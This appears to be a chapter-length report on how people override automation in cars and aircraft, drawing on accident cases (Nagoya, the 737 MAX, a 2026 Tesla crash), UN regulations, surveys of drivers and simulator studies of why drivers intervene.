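| Added input | Adds to the machine's action or opposes it | Stays on and resumes when the input ends | A driver presses the accelerator to overtake with cruise control on |
| Suspension of one function | Takes over part of the task | Stops doing that part and continues with the rest | A driver turns the wheel, and lane centring stops while cruise control holds the speed |
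| Full switch-off | Disconnects the automation | Stops controlling the process | A pilot presses the autopilot disconnect button |
| Veto | Rejects an action before it happens | Drops that action and stays on | A driver cancels an automatic lane change |
| Emergency stop | Stops the process itself | Brings the process to rest | A worker presses the red button on a conveyor belt |

An added input takes the least effort, but the machine resumes when the person lets go, as Degani found when his car accelerated into an intersection. A full switch-off makes it clear who is in control, but gives the operator all the work at once. A veto is useful only if the machine displays its planned action early enough for someone to judge it. An emergency stop is suitable only where standing still is safe, as it is for a conveyor belt, but less so for a car on a motorway and not at all for an aircraft in flight.

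### Brake, accelerator, steering wheel and button

In a partly automated car, the effect of an override depends on which control the driver uses and who built the car. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, compared owner's manuals dated 2021 to 2023 for one model from each of nine brands. All nine cars combined adaptive cruise control, which handles speed and following distance, with lane keeping.

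Pressing the brake switched off adaptive cruise control in all nine cars. It also switched off lane keeping in five of them, while the other four kept steering assistance on. A driver who brakes lightly before a bend may therefore still have steering assistance in one car but not in another.

Pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster than its set speed. In about half of the cars, adaptive cruise control stayed on and could resume control when the driver released the pedal. In the others, holding the pedal down for a long time switched it off, and in two of those cars this also switched off lane keeping.

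Turning the steering wheel switched off lane keeping in five of the nine cars. All nine continued to control speed and following distance, so a car may still be set to hold 110 km/h while its driver swerves round an obstacle.

A button or lever is the clearest way to switch off a function, but it may affect only that function. If a driver cancels only lane keeping, the car still controls its own speed. Automatic emergency braking is normally a separate system and stays on no matter which control the driver uses.

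### Who drivers think is driving

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 838 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, about who would mainly control the speed, distance and steering after each kind of intervention. The table gives the percentage who answered "the driver".

| Intervention | Automation | Speed | Distance | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Partial | 87% | 85% | 77% |
| Accelerator | Partial | 86% | 73% | 44% |
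| Steering wheel | Partial | 46% | 47% | 94% |
| Brake | Conditional | 83% | 74% | 52% |
| Accelerator | Conditional | 82% | 67% | 41% |
| Steering wheel | Conditional | 43% | 43% | 85% |

Most respondents thought that using a control would let them take over its normal function, but they disagreed about which other functions they would take over. Nearly half thought that turning the wheel under partial automation would also give the driver control of the speed, which was wrong for all nine cars. This mistake is fairly harmless while the driver watches the speed, but the car may surprise them by accelerating when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane.

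A driver who wrongly believes the car is still steering is in more danger. 23% of respondents expected a partially automated car to keep steering after they braked. They would have been wrong in five of the nine cars, and drivers can't tell from the brake pedal whether braking turns off automated steering.

With conditional automation, people expected the car to keep doing more of the driving. About 40% said they would not keep their hands on the wheel after pressing the accelerator, and 34% said they would not after braking. After a takeover request, more than 90% understood that they were responsible for all three tasks. A request apparently makes the change of control clearer than the driver's own intervention does.

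The survey's introduction probably raised some of these figures, because it told respondents that the actions in the scenarios might disengage the automation, which would have encouraged them to answer "the driver". The word "mainly" is also ambiguous for a system that only nudges the wheel, because the driver does most of the steering even when it is on. Kim and colleagues take the rarity of "I don't know" (under 3% of answers) as a sign of confidence, but the online survey had no penalty for guessing. Only 229 of the respondents had used both functions. The disagreement between brands doesn't depend on the survey.

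### What the UN rules require

For conditional automation, UN Regulation 157 treats each control differently.

- **Steering:** the driver's input overrides the car's steering once it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which the manufacturer sets to prevent accidental overrides. The threshold has to vary with whether the driver is attentive.
- **Brake:** braking harder than the system overrides its speed control.
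- **Accelerator:** pressing it may override speed control, but must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements.
- **Switching off:** the car needs a dedicated control for this, protected against accidental use, and has to make sure that the driver is in charge of the steering when the system goes off.

A firm press on either pedal also starts a takeover request. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car keeps steering during the request. The 48% of respondents who expected a conditionally automated car to keep steering after the driver brakes would be right about such a car, at least for the next few seconds. Once the system is off, the car is not allowed to switch to partial automation by itself, so drivers don't have to work out which part of the driving is left to them. Emergency braking and similar safety systems stay on.

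Regulation 157 also contains an exception to the driver's priority. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may reduce or suppress that input.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, its name for partial automation. It requires the car to show the driver the system's status, and it describes an override as a temporary input that takes priority over the system's control of speed or steering. Such an override need not switch anything off. The definition would fit both a car that resumes steering when the driver relaxes and one that waits for a new command, so it alone does not remove the differences between brands.

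### Overriding by accident

Regulation 157 requires a threshold because people touch controls by accident. On 29 December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were busy with a faulty landing-gear light while the autopilot held 2,000 feet. One of the pilots probably nudged the control column, and a light force was enough to release the altitude hold while leaving the autopilot otherwise on. Nobody noticed the gradual descent until seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades, and 101 people died.

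A higher threshold would make such accidents rarer but deliberate overrides harder. UN Regulation 79, the older rules on steering equipment, limits the force a driver needs to overcome lane centring to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. A frightened driver will easily exceed that, and so might a sleeping one who slumps against the wheel. A force sensor alone cannot distinguish between the two, which is a good reason to check the driver's attention as well.

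### Nagoya: two controllers and one aircraft

On 26 April 1994, the copilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), he accidentally triggered the GO lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon a landing. Thrust increased, and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The FAA's accident summary, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, reports that he pushed the control column forward to get back down.

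The captain noticed the mistake and told the copilot to disengage the go-around mode. Six seconds later, both autopilots came on at almost the same time, according to the timeline in the official report, hosted by the University of Bielefeld. The go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the copilot kept pushing the nose down.

The copilot and autopilot could work against each other because this type of aircraft has two surfaces that control its pitch. The copilot's column moved the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the tail. The autopilot moved the whole horizontal stabiliser, to which the elevators are attached. As the copilot pushed, the autopilot turned the stabiliser towards nose-up to compensate, so he had to push harder for the same effect. For a while the two inputs largely cancelled out, and the aircraft's path gave little sign of how far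 the stabiliser had moved. The autopilot was hiding the effect of the pilot's input, much as Bainbridge said automatic control can hide a developing fault.

The copilot also appears to have pressed the switch that normally adjusts the stabiliser, presumably to make the column lighter, but it did nothing while the autopilots were on. The crew eventually disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed close to its nose-up limit. When thrust increased again, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board, according to Aviation Safety Network.

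The copilot pushed on the control column, a natural way to override the autopilot, but in go-around mode this did not disconnect it. Airbus had already developed a modification that made the autopilot disconnect in this mode if the pilot pushed hard enough. It had only recommended the change, and the airline planned to install it when the computers next needed repair. The crew also contributed to the accident, since the captain had noticed that the autopilot was in the wrong mode and they had a disconnect button. But the same push would have disconnected the autopilot in several other modes, so the design made a mode error more likely when the pilots had little time to think.

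In the 1972 Everglades accident, a light touch released one autopilot function without the crew noticing, while in the 1994 Nagoya accident, a hard push released nothing. These accidents call for opposite changes to the force needed to override the autopilot. A designer can address both by requiring a firm push that disconnects the autopilot completely and triggers an alarm the crew can't miss.

### The 737 MAX: an override the crew did not know, or could not use

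The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel too light in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high, MCAS moved the stabiliser towards nose-down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up.

FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), the US aviation regulator's review of the Boeing 737 MAX, explains how one faulty sensor made the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software dangerous. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and pushed the nose down if the reading was falsely high. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control column, but releasing them reset MCAS, which repeated its command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount,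 regardless of its current position.

Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by $m$ units each time and the pilot moves it back by $r$. Starting from position $s_0$, after $n$ cycles it stands at

$$s_n = s_0 - n\,(m - r)$$

If $m$ is 2.5 and the pilot restores only 2 units each time, five cycles leave the aircraft as far out of trim as one full command with no correction, so a pilot who overrides the system every time can still lose control if each correction is slightly too small.

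Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the crew did not know about MCAS, an automatic system that could push the nose down. Pulling back on the column normally stops the electric trim motor if an automatic system is wrongly pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled that cut-off for MCAS because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back therefore had different effects depending on which system was moving the stabiliser, and the pilots could not see which one it was.

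The captain countered 21 successive MCAS commands with the thumb switches, and the aircraft kept flying. He never mentioned this in the published cockpit transcript. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim back far enough. Meanwhile, a stall warning was shaking the captain's column and several displays disagreed. Barshi and colleagues suggest that the captain may not have been fully aware of what he was doing, which would explain why he did not tell the first officer, but a recording cannot establish this.

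The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same fault on 10 March 2019, after Boeing had issued instructions for dealing with it. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* gives the stabiliser's position in units, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down. The first MCAS command moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1. After the captain corrected the trim, the second command moved it to 0.4. The pilots then trimmed it back to 2.3, only half its original setting.

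They then used the cutout switches, as the instructions required, and the third command had no effect. But those switches also cut the power to the pilots' thumb switches. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes that this left the crew with only the hand-operated wheel to move the stabiliser. The aircraft was accelerating with its engines still at take-off thrust, and the air pressed so hard on the tail that turning the wheel would have taken too much force and time. About two and a half minutes later, the crew made two brief electric trim inputs, which means the power was back on. MCAS activated again and took the stabiliser down to 1.0. All 157 people on board died.

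Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. The Ethiopian report gave only MCAS as the probable cause. US investigators responded that the crew could have recovered under the existing procedures, and added the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and management of thrust as a cause. France's BEA also thought the crew's actions had played a role. The aircraft would have been much easier to control if the crew had applied more electric trim before using the cutout switches and had used less thrust. But a procedure is a weak safeguard against the failure of one sensor if it works only when a pilot does several things promptly and in the right order under a continuous stall warning.

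The FAA's remedy supports the second point. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew performs an emergency procedure. The new MCAS compares readings from two sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once for each high-angle event, and the pilot's trim switches no longer reset it. It also stops early enough for the pilot to control the aircraft with the column alone. The *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), from the European aviation regulator EASA, adds that a monitor now stops any unintended nose-down trim that the crew could not easily recover from by hand. The manual wheel remains, and EASA judged that the greatest force it might require is acceptable with the new software and training.

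### Katy, Texas: when the override may be the error

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, that ended at a junction where cars had to turn right. The car went straight and hit a house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), killing a woman inside. The speed limit was 30 mph. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

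Press accounts differ on which system was on. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls it Autopilot, and so did the driver, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Tesla has sold both basic Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which are forms of partial automation. Basic Autopilot keeps a car in its lane at a set speed. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also makes turns, so a driver using it could expect the car to turn right at the end of the street.

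Some coverage also went further than the NTSB did. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) says a human was steering the car. The NTSB reported what the driver did with the accelerator, but its preliminary report doesn't say who or what was steering. In the nine-brand comparison, pressing the accelerator in a Tesla did not switch off lane keeping, although it used a 2023 manual. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash.

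It is also unclear whether the driver meant to override the system. He told police that he had passed out, but The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Those searches suggest impatience with the system, but they do not show that he pressed the accelerator deliberately, and he might have mistaken it for the brake. Police arrested him on a manslaughter charge, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

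On any of these accounts, the car gave priority to an input that no attentive driver would have had a good reason to make. Giving the accelerator priority is usually sensible, since a driver may need to clear a railway crossing or get out of the way of a lorry, and the car may not detect the danger. But when a car's map and sensors show that it is heading straight for a house, there is some reason to doubt a full press of the pedal. Regulation 157 would let a conditionally automated car suppress such an input, but it did not apply to this car.

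### Who should have the last word

Aircraft makers have argued for decades about whether pilots should be able to override the limits set by flight computers. From the A320 onwards, Airbus built hard limits into its electronic flight controls. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding 2.5 times the force of gravity, whatever the pilot does with the controls. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

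Hard limits let a pilot avoiding a mountain pull the stick all the way back at once without fear of stalling or breaking the aircraft. With a soft limit, the pilot has to find the aircraft's limit by feel, and will probably stop short of it or exceed it. The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at roughly five times the force of gravity, twice the Airbus limit. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed. Defenders of hard limits can reply that their system would probably have prevented the upset, so the recovery is weak evidence for soft limits.

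A hard limit also depends on accurate sensor data. In 2008 the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 acted on false angle-of-attack data and twice pitched the aircraft down, injuring more than 100 people. The crew could not immediately override the first movement. Air France 447, by contrast, lost its stall protection when its speed readings disagreed, and the crew then stalled it. MCAS fit poorly with Boeing's general approach, because pilots could not stop it by pulling harder on the column.

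*Authority and Responsibility in Human–Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) questions whether the person should always have the final say. It uses probability theory to argue that a machine may be justified in acting without an order when a person fails to do something necessary or starts to do something dangerous. A warning leaves authority with the person, but helps only if they respond in time. In the illustrative distribution of takeover times in the previous section, only about 27% of drivers have acted within two seconds, so a warning given two seconds before a collision would usually come too late.

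Their argument for giving the machine authority holds only when the machine is right about the danger. MCAS also acted without an order, because a false sensor reading indicated a high angle of attack. A system with that power needs independent sensors and a limit on how much harm a mistaken intervention can do. Brief emergency braking limits that harm reasonably well. Lawmakers often take a simpler approach. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to override them.

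### When overriding costs more than it saves

Whether an override function reduces harm depends on how often the automation errs and how often people override it wrongly. Suppose that in 100,000 situations the automation makes 10 errors. People catch 6 of them, but they also override a correct action about 100 times. An uncaught error costs 100 units and a wrong override costs 5. The net benefit of the override function is

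$$B = h\,e\,C - f\,c$$

where $e$ is the number of automation errors, $h$ the share that people catch, $C$ the cost of an uncaught error, $f$ the number of wrong overrides and $c$ the cost of each.

| | Automation errs 10 times | Automation errs once |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of errors with no override function | 1,000 | 100 |
| Saved by correct overrides | 600 | 60 |
| Cost of wrong overrides | 500 | 500 |
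| Total cost with the override function | 900 | 540 |

With ten errors, the function removes 600 from the total and adds 500, a small improvement. With one error, it removes 60 on average and still adds 500, so the total is more than five times what it would be without the function. It breaks even at about 8.3 errors per 100,000 situations. The people in the second column are equally good at their job, but they have fewer errors to catch and just as many chances to interfere with a correct action.

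The same costs imply a rule for a single decision. If $p$ is the probability that the automation is wrong, overriding is worthwhile when $pC$ exceeds $(1-p)c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{C + c} = \frac{5}{105} \approx 4.8\%$$

In the first column, 6 of the 106 overrides (5.7%) are correct, which is just above the threshold. In the second column, about 0.6% are correct. An operator could do better by giving up the overrides for which they have the least evidence. If that halved the wrong overrides and lost only one of the six correct ones, the gain in the first column would rise from 100 to 250.

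These results assume that a correct override prevents the whole cost of an error, that all errors cost the same, and that all wrong overrides cost the same. If one wrong override in 100 were as costly as an uncaught error, the wrong overrides would cost 595 and cancel almost the entire gain. If the single remaining error in the second column cost 1,000 instead of 100, the override function would save 600 and be worth keeping. Rare disasters can therefore change the result for or against an override function, and their costs are the ones for which the least data exist.

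The example also assumes that people behave the same way when the automation improves. As their trust grows, they might override less, which would reduce wrong overrides, but they would probably also watch less and catch a smaller share of the errors. The calculation also assumes that the error rate is known and stable. A faulty software update could raise it overnight in every car of the same model, and the override would then be far more useful than its average record suggests.

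If the total is unfavourable, the designer can limit the override instead of removing it altogether. They could keep the emergency stop but remove the ability to add input, or let the person override only where they have information that the machine lacks, such as a police officer's hand signals. Each of these changes affects the number of errors caught and the number of wrong overrides separately, so the designer needs to estimate both for each type of override, and can't get either estimate from an overall figure for how often people intervene.

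## Why drivers want an override and how its design changes what they do

An override function can do more harm than good if the automation rarely errs, but drivers want one anyway. Designers need to know why, because different reasons call for different controls. A driver who fears a crash needs a way to stop the car, while one who thinks it takes bends too slowly only needs a way to adjust its speed slightly.

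### What drivers ask for

Schoettle and Sivak (2016), in *Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation*, asked 618 licensed US drivers whether a completely self-driving car should still have a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, so that drivers could take over if they wanted to. 94.5% said yes, compared with 96.2% in an identical survey a year earlier.

Dislike of automation cannot fully explain why drivers want an override. In the same survey, 15.5% of drivers said they would most like their own car to be completely self-driving, but only 5.5% were willing to do without controls. So at least 10% of the sample, or about two-thirds of those who preferred a completely self-driving car, wanted to be able to drive it themselves.

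Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, also report that three in four of the 8,567 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026 wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong. People who had ridden in one were just as likely to want this, although 72% of them said they would be comfortable riding alone in such a car, compared with 21% of everyone else. Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car, and 71% would be uncomfortable doing so, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

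Drivers also want a say in smaller decisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, surveyed more than 1,000 drivers about partial automation. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) reports that more of them preferred systems that required hands on the wheel than hands-free ones. They overwhelmingly wanted to start each automated lane change themselves.

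People who already own such systems gave a different answer. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation from four carmakers. Depending on the make, only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved in the steering, and 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle things. Experience may make people want to steer less, or people who dislike steering may be the ones who buy these cars.

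How much people want control may also depend on what they are used to. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became more comfortable over those years with the idea of fully automated trains, but less comfortable with fully automated cars, taxis and buses. This could be because passengers have never controlled trains, but trains also run on rails, which makes them look easier to automate.

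Respondents to these questions did not have to pay extra for the steering wheel, accept a higher risk of crashing or say how often they would use it. Someone may want an override as a backup and never use it. The 2026 question also mentioned something going wrong, which prompts people to imagine a failure they could fix.

People may also care less about keeping control once they have tried a highly automated car. In a survey reported in *Assessing Kentucky Drivers' Acceptance and Behaviors of Automated Driving* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2021), the absence of human control was one of the concerns that put people off buying an automated car. The researchers then had 60 people try several levels of automation in a simulator. About three-quarters liked high automation best, in which the car never needed their help, and only 3% preferred conditional automation. However, these drivers couldn't get hurt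 in a simulator, so they had less reason to want an override.

### Speed limiters with and without an override

Trials of speed limiters provide better evidence because drivers had to use the system day to day. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares a car's speed with the local limit and either warns the driver or holds the car to the limit.

*Would those who need ISA use it?* examines a speed limiter that drivers could switch on and off. They used it for about half of their driving. Drivers who found it useful and pleasant used it more, and those who admitted enjoying speeding used it less. An average rate of use can therefore make a voluntary limiter look more effective than it is, as this example with invented figures shows.

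| | 80 moderate drivers | 20 fast drivers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of speeding a month without a limiter | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Share of driving with the limiter on | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Hours of speeding prevented | 48 | 20 | 68 |

If everyone drives the same amount, the limiter is on for half of all driving but prevents only 24% of the speeding. The real effect would probably be smaller, because drivers would tend to switch the limiter off when they wanted to speed.

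A limiter with no override would prevent as much speeding if only 24% of cars had one, provided those cars were representative. The case for an override therefore depends partly on how many people would reject the strict version. *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation* (Katteler, 2005) describes a Dutch field test of this question, in which 120 people drove for six weeks with a limiter that kept them from exceeding local speed limits. Katteler points out that such a system might do more for safety than a permissive one but fail for lack of public support.

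British researchers tested a milder version, which drivers could override by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator all the way down. According to ISA-UK's *Results of Field Trial 3*, the researchers had expected drivers to feel less in control with the limiter, but their sense of control hardly changed. Drivers also reported speeding less while they had the limiter. An override may be enough to preserve the feeling of control even if people seldom use it. But every car in the trial had an override, so the result does not show how the same drivers would have felt without one.

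Drivers may also dislike systems that leave the decision to them. The European Transport Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Interface Study* (2020) describes research in which drivers rated automatic speed control as more acceptable than an audible warning or a vibrating pedal. They found the warnings annoying, even though the warnings took no control away from them.

### Why people override a car that is coping

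Drivers might override automation because they doubt it can handle the situation, dislike how it drives, feel responsible for the outcome or want to act for themselves. These motives are hard to separate, since a driver who brakes before a bend could be acting on any of them.

A Japanese simulator experiment shows how often people intervene when they don't need to. In *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) had 23 people ride in a conditionally automated car on a two-lane street, where it had to use the opposite lane to get past a stopped vehicle. Each participant faced 12 versions of this situation, all of which the car could handle. They knew that the car would not ask them to take over and that they could intervene if they felt unsafe or disagreed with it, but they had not been told that it could handle every case.

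Participants took over in 57 of the 276 events and said they had wanted to in another 108. How often they took over depended strongly on the gap in the oncoming traffic.

| Gap in oncoming traffic | What the car did | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 m | Overtook without stopping | 8 of 92 (9%) |
| About 266 m | Stopped and waited for a larger gap | 34 of 92 (37%) |
| About 33 m | Stopped and waited for a larger gap | 15 of 92 (16%) |

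People intervened most when the right decision was least obvious. Muslim and colleagues conclude that drivers took over because they thought the car was driving unsafely, not because they wanted to do something riskier. The participants' comments partly support this. Several doubted that the car had detected distant oncoming vehicles, and some complained that the display did not show these vehicles. Showing what the car had detected might remove these doubts.

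But impatience could also explain the figures. A gap of 266 metres is large enough to tempt a driver to go without stopping, which the car did not do. These were also the only scenarios in which people who took over finished the manoeuvre significantly faster than the car did. Some participants said they would take control when the car was too slow or cautious.

The drivers' average trust in automated vehicles rose from 3.69 before the experiment to 4.56 afterwards, so people can come to trust a machine more even while repeatedly overriding it. But all the participants were researchers at a car-research institute, and ordinary drivers might intervene more or less often.

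Evidence from real roads suggests more clearly that drivers take over to change the driving style. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes recordings of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were unnecessary. Drivers were adjusting the car's behaviour to their wishes, usually for reasons unrelated to traffic. Individual drivers consistently intervened in a few particular curves on their commute, but not in all similar ones. If they had doubted the system's ability to handle curves, they would have been more likely to intervene in all of them.

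Drivers also treat assistance systems differently depending on how well they work. *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2026), from Region I of the FIA, the international motoring federation, reports that 69% of European drivers surveyed used adaptive cruise control frequently or always, and only 12.8% switched it off. But about a third switched off lane keeping, and nearly another third did not use it. If drivers cared only about being in control, we would expect them to reject both systems about equally. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* mentions false alarms, constant beeping and jerky steering corrections that are hard to override. People who switch off lane keeping for these reasons may not object to sharing control with a better system.

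The evidence about responsibility is less direct. A driver who must answer for a crash has a good reason to want a way to prevent it, even if the machine drives better on average. But responsibility can also discourage intervention, because someone who takes over and then crashes may be blamed more than someone who left the machine alone. None of these studies compared drivers who would bear the blame with drivers who would not, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

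### A little control over a forecast

The best evidence that people value control for its own sake comes from office-style tasks. In 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published three experiments in which people forecast outcomes such as students' scores on a standardised test. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts and could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model that they knew to be imperfect.

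More people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and they did better as a result. People who could move a forecast by only two percentiles were about as willing to use the model as those who could move it by ten. The two-percentile limit should have put off anyone who wanted to correct large errors, so people seem to have wanted some control, but not necessarily much.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that such adjustments give people a sense of control and may make the final decision feel like their own. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a review that lists five causes of algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use algorithms even when they outperform people. Lack of perceived control is one, and the others include false expectations and weak incentives. This reluctance is not universal. *Knowing About Knowing*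 (2023) describes research in which people gave more weight to an algorithm's decision than to a person's.

These experiments support a narrower design than a full override. People who can move a forecast by only two percentiles cannot make a good one much worse, but a driver who can turn the steering wheel freely can put the car into a ditch. The closest equivalent in a car would be a control that lets the driver shift the car by up to half a metre within its lane, or change its speed by a few kilometres per hour.

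### Switching the plant to manual at night

The preference for manual control is older than automated cars. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She does not identify the plant or report asking the operators why they did it.

Her own explanation is that operators with the necessary skill know they can take over if they have to. Without that skill, she argues, they have one of the worst types of job, which is boring but carries great responsibility and gives them no chance to acquire the abilities it requires. A job that consists only of monitoring also lowers workers' standing, both at the plant and outside it.

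On this account, the night shift was also getting the practice that a supervisor normally loses. But this may have reduced production, and the workers may simply have been bored. Bainbridge also cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979), which found that operators of easily controlled processes had lower stress and better health, whether they controlled the process by hand or through adequate automation. This suggests that operators can be content with automation if it reliably does what they want.

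### Cars that share the steering

Carmakers differ in how their lane centring responds when the driver steers. In the cars that Mueller and colleagues studied, Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, which the researchers call cooperative steering. Tesla's and General Motors' (GM) systems switched off. Tesla drivers then had to turn lane centring back on themselves, while GM's system could resume once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane.

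The 1,260 owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a car of their own make, with the automation on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup towing a trailer that was touching the lane line. In the last, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car overtook them. The owners said what they would do with the steering and their hands in each situation, and what they would do without automation. These are the answers for the weaving trailer.

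| System | When the driver steers within the lane | Would steer to one side, automation off | Would steer to one side, automation on | Would have no hands on the wheel, automation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Lane centring switches off | 48% | 33% | 9% |
| GM Super Cruise | Lane centring switches off | 45% | 33% | 11% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Lane centring stays on | 43% | 44% | 7% |
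| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Lane centring stays on | 54% | 41% | 3% |

Mueller and colleagues adjusted the steering results for what owners would do without automation, and the hands-on-wheel results for how often owners normally drove hands-free. After adjustment, owners of cooperative systems were 29% more likely to say they would steer away from the weaving trailer. They were also 48% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel, which corresponds to about 5% of owners instead of about 10%. On the clear road, the two groups hardly differed in whether they would keep their hands off the wheel.

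Owners of the two cooperative systems also answered differently. Ford owners were about as ready to steer with the automation on as with it off. The share of Nissan owners ready to steer was 13 percentage points lower with the automation on, a fall similar to those among Tesla and GM owners. Nissan's high figure with the automation on seems to come partly from owners who steer more in any case. The answer options differed slightly between the two questions, which may affect the size of these falls, but the difference was the same for every make.

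More puzzlingly, most owners did not know which design they had. In all four groups, the majority thought that their lane centring stayed on while they steered. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Alexandra Mueller suggests that drivers may become less willing to intervene if they have to keep reactivating the system. A driver might learn to leave the wheel alone without noticing why, and so still give the wrong answer in a survey.

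The survey cannot confirm this explanation because the owners chose their cars, and people who like to keep their hands on the wheel may have preferred certain makes. The owners also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do. A stronger test would assign drivers at random to two versions of the same car and record their hand positions and steering for several months.

### The button and the steering wheel

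Researchers at Stanford University, including Wendy Ju, assigned people to different controls, but only in a simulator. *Take the Wheel* (Mok, Johns and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which an automated car weaved noticeably within its lane for ten seconds on four occasions. The drivers did not have to respond to the weaving.

Ten adults could intervene only by pressing a button that switched the automation off. Another ten could also grab the wheel, which gave them control until they let go. Nine people in the second group intervened at least once, compared with five in the first. Some of those who did not intervene said that the car was not driving badly enough to justify turning the automation off.

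This result is weaker than its reported p-value of .05 suggests, because that value comes from a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for such small groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about .14. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 teenagers and 20 people aged 60 to 77, and the extra option made almost no difference. Seven teenagers intervened with the option and six without it, while three older drivers intervened with each set of controls. Across all three age groups, 19 of 30 people intervened with the extra option and 14 of 30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

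The older drivers had noticed the weaving, but on average they rated the automation's driving above their own. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people choose manual control when they are more confident in themselves than in the machine.

The experiments give firmer evidence about which control drivers try first. In the button-only groups, 11 of the 30 drivers first tried to correct the car with the steering wheel, even though the experimenters had told them to switch off the automation with the button. Turning the wheel had no effect. One driver turned it almost 90 degrees and held it there. A driver who does this in a real emergency loses time and may think they have already taken over.

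Drivers who grabbed the wheel had full control of the steering, accelerator and brake while they held it, as they would have had after pressing the button. The main difference was that the automation resumed when they let go. Mok and colleagues infer that drivers were more willing to intervene when they did not feel that they were taking back the whole driving task. But drivers who had the option to grab the wheel rated the automation as less safe, probably because the car corrected its path sharply when they released it.

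### Feeling in control and being safer

People's satisfaction with an override can depend on what they believe about it. In the survey of owners, drivers were more likely to approve of how their system responded to steering if they thought it stayed on when they steered. Many Tesla and GM owners were wrong about this, so some drivers approved of a feature their cars didn't have. Safety depends on what the controls do and whether people use them at the right time.

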